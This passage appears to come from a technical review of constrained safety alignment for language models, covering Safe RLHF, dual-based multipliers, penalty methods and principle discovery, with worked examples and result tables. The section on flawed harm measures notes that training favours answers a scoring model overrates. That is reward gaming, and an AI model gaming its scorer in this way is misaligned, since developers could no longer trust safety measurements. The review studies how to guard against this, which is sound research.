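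They also compared it with KL-penalised reinforcement learning on 17 constraints that every text had to satisfy, such as containing a particular word. Reinforcement learning satisfied the constraints slightly more often, but its texts were less varied and its training was much less stable. When the constraint was to sound very positive, 4,418 of its 10,000 samples were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism. The training procedure must have stopped far from the solution to the KL-penalised objective, because with a yes-or-no reward that solution keeps all the positive sentences in their original proportions. The other method's target has the same proportions, and it produced no such repetition. This result illustrates why Korbak and colleagues want to separate the choice of a target from the way it is approximated.

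### Setting a bound on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) constrained the harmfulness of a chatbot's answers. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. A cost above zero means that an answer is harmful. They wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but this is difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, using a multiplier that changes during training.

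This relaxation allows more harmful answers than the 1% limit does, because it averages cost scores instead of counting harmful answers. If nine answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. The developer can compensate by tightening the limit, but the limit still does not correspond to a particular rate of harmful answers.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on a test set that included prompts designed to provoke harm. Crowdworkers judged these answers, so the improvement doesn't depend on the accuracy of the cost model. However, each later round added new prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous model, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier.

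Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but the model trained with a changing multiplier still came out ahead in GPT-4's evaluations. This is a little surprising, because a multiplier that has settled is just a weight, and in the exact problem over distributions a fixed weight of the same size gives the same solution. The advantage must come from the gaps between the seven weights, from how training behaves before the multiplier settles, or from chance.

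### Solving for the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid adjusting the multiplier during training. The dual problem depends only on the original model, so they can solve it in advance:

1. Generate answers from the original model and score each one for helpfulness and safety.
2. Solve the dual for the multiplier.
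3. Train the language model once, using the helpfulness score plus the multiplier times the safety score as its reward.

The last step is ordinary training with a fixed weight. Trying a different bound only requires solving the dual and training again, with the same answers and scores.

Huang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts with 128 answers each. They report that about 600 prompts were enough for a stable multiplier, but with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt the estimate was too large, especially for strict bounds. A strict bound depends on the safest answers, and a small sample may contain hardly any of them. They then trained models for a range of bounds and found that the dual predicted the improvement in safety scores well. The scores came from the same safety model used in training, so this confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the answers were safer. In separate comparisons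 by GPT-4, their method gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety among those they tested, including Safe RLHF.

The multiplier can also be applied without training the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that trades off reward and cost while the model generates text. The same paper describes successors to Safe RLHF that replace its bound on the average cost. One requires the constraint to hold with high confidence, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs, so that many harmless answers would not offset a few very harmful ones.

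### A fixed penalty on the excess

Other researchers want to drop the multiplier. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that adjusting it makes training unstable and guarantees the constraint only for an average over training, not for the final model. They use a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit:

average reward − C max(0, average cost − limit)

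This is the linear penalty on the excess described in earlier sections. It is exact once C is larger than the multiplier. In the 1% example with β = 1, any C above 2.40 gives exactly 1%, while C = 2 leaves 1.5%.

Pandit and colleagues prove a weaker result that doesn't require knowing the multiplier. If the reward is always between −R and R, they state that a weight of R/ε keeps the excess below ε. The idea is sound, but the usual argument gives 2R/ε, because two policies' average rewards can differ by as much as 2R. In practice they choose a moderate weight without using R, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained. As they acknowledge, their constraint also applies only to the average answer, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is safe.

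Human evaluators preferred the researchers' model to existing ones in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers also replaced the cost model, so this result doesn't show that a fixed penalty is better than a learned multiplier.

Several papers keep the multiplier and try to make it more stable. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a version of the updates with a convergence guarantee for the final model, which answers one of Pandit and colleagues' objections in theory. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) tests the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty, on fine-tuning with a separate constraint for each training example.

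| | Standard Lagrangian | Augmented Lagrangian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best value for the worst violations | 3.54 | 2.499 |
| Ranking score, step size 0.001 | 0.488 | 0.724 to 0.743 |
| Ranking score, best reported | 0.711 (step size 1) | 0.743 |

The ranking score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct item always comes first. The range in the second row covers step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. With a well-chosen step size, the standard method comes close to the augmented one on this score. The augmented method's main advantage is that it is much less sensitive to step size. It also reduced the worst violations by about 30%.

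Stating a bound doesn't remove all the tuning. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) concerns steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity and can unintentionally weaken its safety training. Its method repairs the vectors with learned multipliers, so the researchers didn't have to set a weight for each loss. But they still chose one tolerance by experiment, picking the smallest value that returned safety almost to normal. They also note that the problem isn't convex, so training may end with the constraints slightly violated.

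### What if the measure of harm is wrong?

All these methods constrain a score, and the score can be wrong. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of unacceptable answers and never flags an acceptable one. In the 1% example, it flags 8% of the original model's answers and misses another 2%. If the developer limits flagged answers to 1%, about 3.2% of answers are still unacceptable. The missed answers make up about 2.2%, slightly more than before, because the tilt makes every unflagged answer more probable. Even with a limit of zero, about 2.2% of answers are unacceptable.

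False alarms have the opposite effect. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer is that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this answer 0.80 and classed it as unsafe, while Pandit and colleagues' model scored it 0.05. Safe RLHF's cost model also classed as unsafe a refusal to help obtain government data, apparently because it contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". A multiplier based on such scores discourages the model from explaining why it refuses.

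They trace part of the problem to the training data. The cost model learns from labels, which classify each answer as safe or unsafe, and from comparisons of which answer is more harmful. Five answers have five labels but ten possible comparisons. Even if all five are safe, the comparisons push up the cost of the least safe one, and can push it high enough that the model classifies that answer as unsafe. Their remedy is to train on labels alone.

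Dai and colleagues had tried something similar and found the opposite. When they replaced their cost model with a plain safety classifier, training was much less effective at reducing harm. They argue that the model learns which direction to improve in from comparisons and where the limit is from labels. The two groups used different data and penalties, so it isn't clear which is right. Dai and colleagues' cost model did become less reliable as a classifier, with accuracy falling from 95.6% in the first round to about 85% in the next two.

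Errors also tend to grow with the strength of the tilt. Huang and colleagues prove that their trained model meets the true bound up to a multiple of the safety model's error, but they define that error on answers from the original model. The more training changes the answers, the less informative that figure is about the trained model's answers. Training also favours answers that the scoring model overrates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, at the same divergence, training with an explicit KL penalty achieves higher measured reward than stopping training early, but no higher true reward. A developer therefore has to check the constraint with a different measure from the one used in training, such as human judgement of a sample of answers.

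### Compressing the principles a model learns from

In the methods described so far, people decide what to constrain. In *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025) have a language model generate its own principles, such as "be direct", and use posterior regularisation to keep the list short enough for a person to read.

One method treats a principle for improving an answer as a latent variable that connects a first attempt to a better answer. The model answers a prompt, then receives a good reference answer and generates principles that could have led to it. It revises its first attempt using each principle. If the best revision is closer to the reference than the first attempt, that revision and its principle become training data. Training on these examples teaches the model to state a principle and revise its answer without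 a reference. Alternating between collecting examples and training on them is a form of expectation maximisation.

This produces thousands of principles, many of them nearly the same. Ramji and colleagues group them by meaning and choose the most central member of each group as its representative. The constraint feature for a group is 1 for any member except the representative. Its average under the regularised posterior must be zero, so the posterior can use only the representatives.

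They write that solving for the multipliers would take too much computation for a large network, so they relabel the data instead, replacing every principle with its group's representative. Computation may not be the real obstacle, because with a bound of zero the exact projection just removes every principle that isn't a representative and rescales what is left. But most prompts have only a few sampled principles, and often none of them is a representative, so the exact projection would throw away much of the data.

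Relabelling keeps the data but gives a different distribution from the exact projection. Suppose that for one prompt, "directness" has probability 0.1 and "brevity" 0.3, with directness representing both, while "empathy" has 0.2 and "warmth" 0.4, with empathy representing both. The exact projection rescales the representatives' own probabilities to sum to 1, which gives directness 1/3 and empathy 2/3. Relabelling adds up each group, which gives 0.4 and 0.6. Relabelling seems more sensible here, since a group's weight shouldn't depend on how its probability is split among its members. But it pairs the new label with a revision that the model wrote for the old one.

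The table shows win rates, in per cent, on AlpacaEval after four rounds of training. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares each answer with one from a reference model.

| Model | Original | Trained on revisions without principles | All principles | Representatives only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.9 | 31.8 | 33.4 | 34.9 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 35.6 | 38.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.4 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.9 |

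Training on the revisions produced most of the improvement, and stating the principles added 1.6 to 2.8 points. Using only the representatives made little further difference. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, which is scored out of ten, the two versions were within 0.02 points of each other. The constraint is useful because people can inspect what the model is learning from. By the fourth round, the list was at most about half as long as in the first, and Ramji and colleagues recommend that a person review it after each round for potentially harmful principles.
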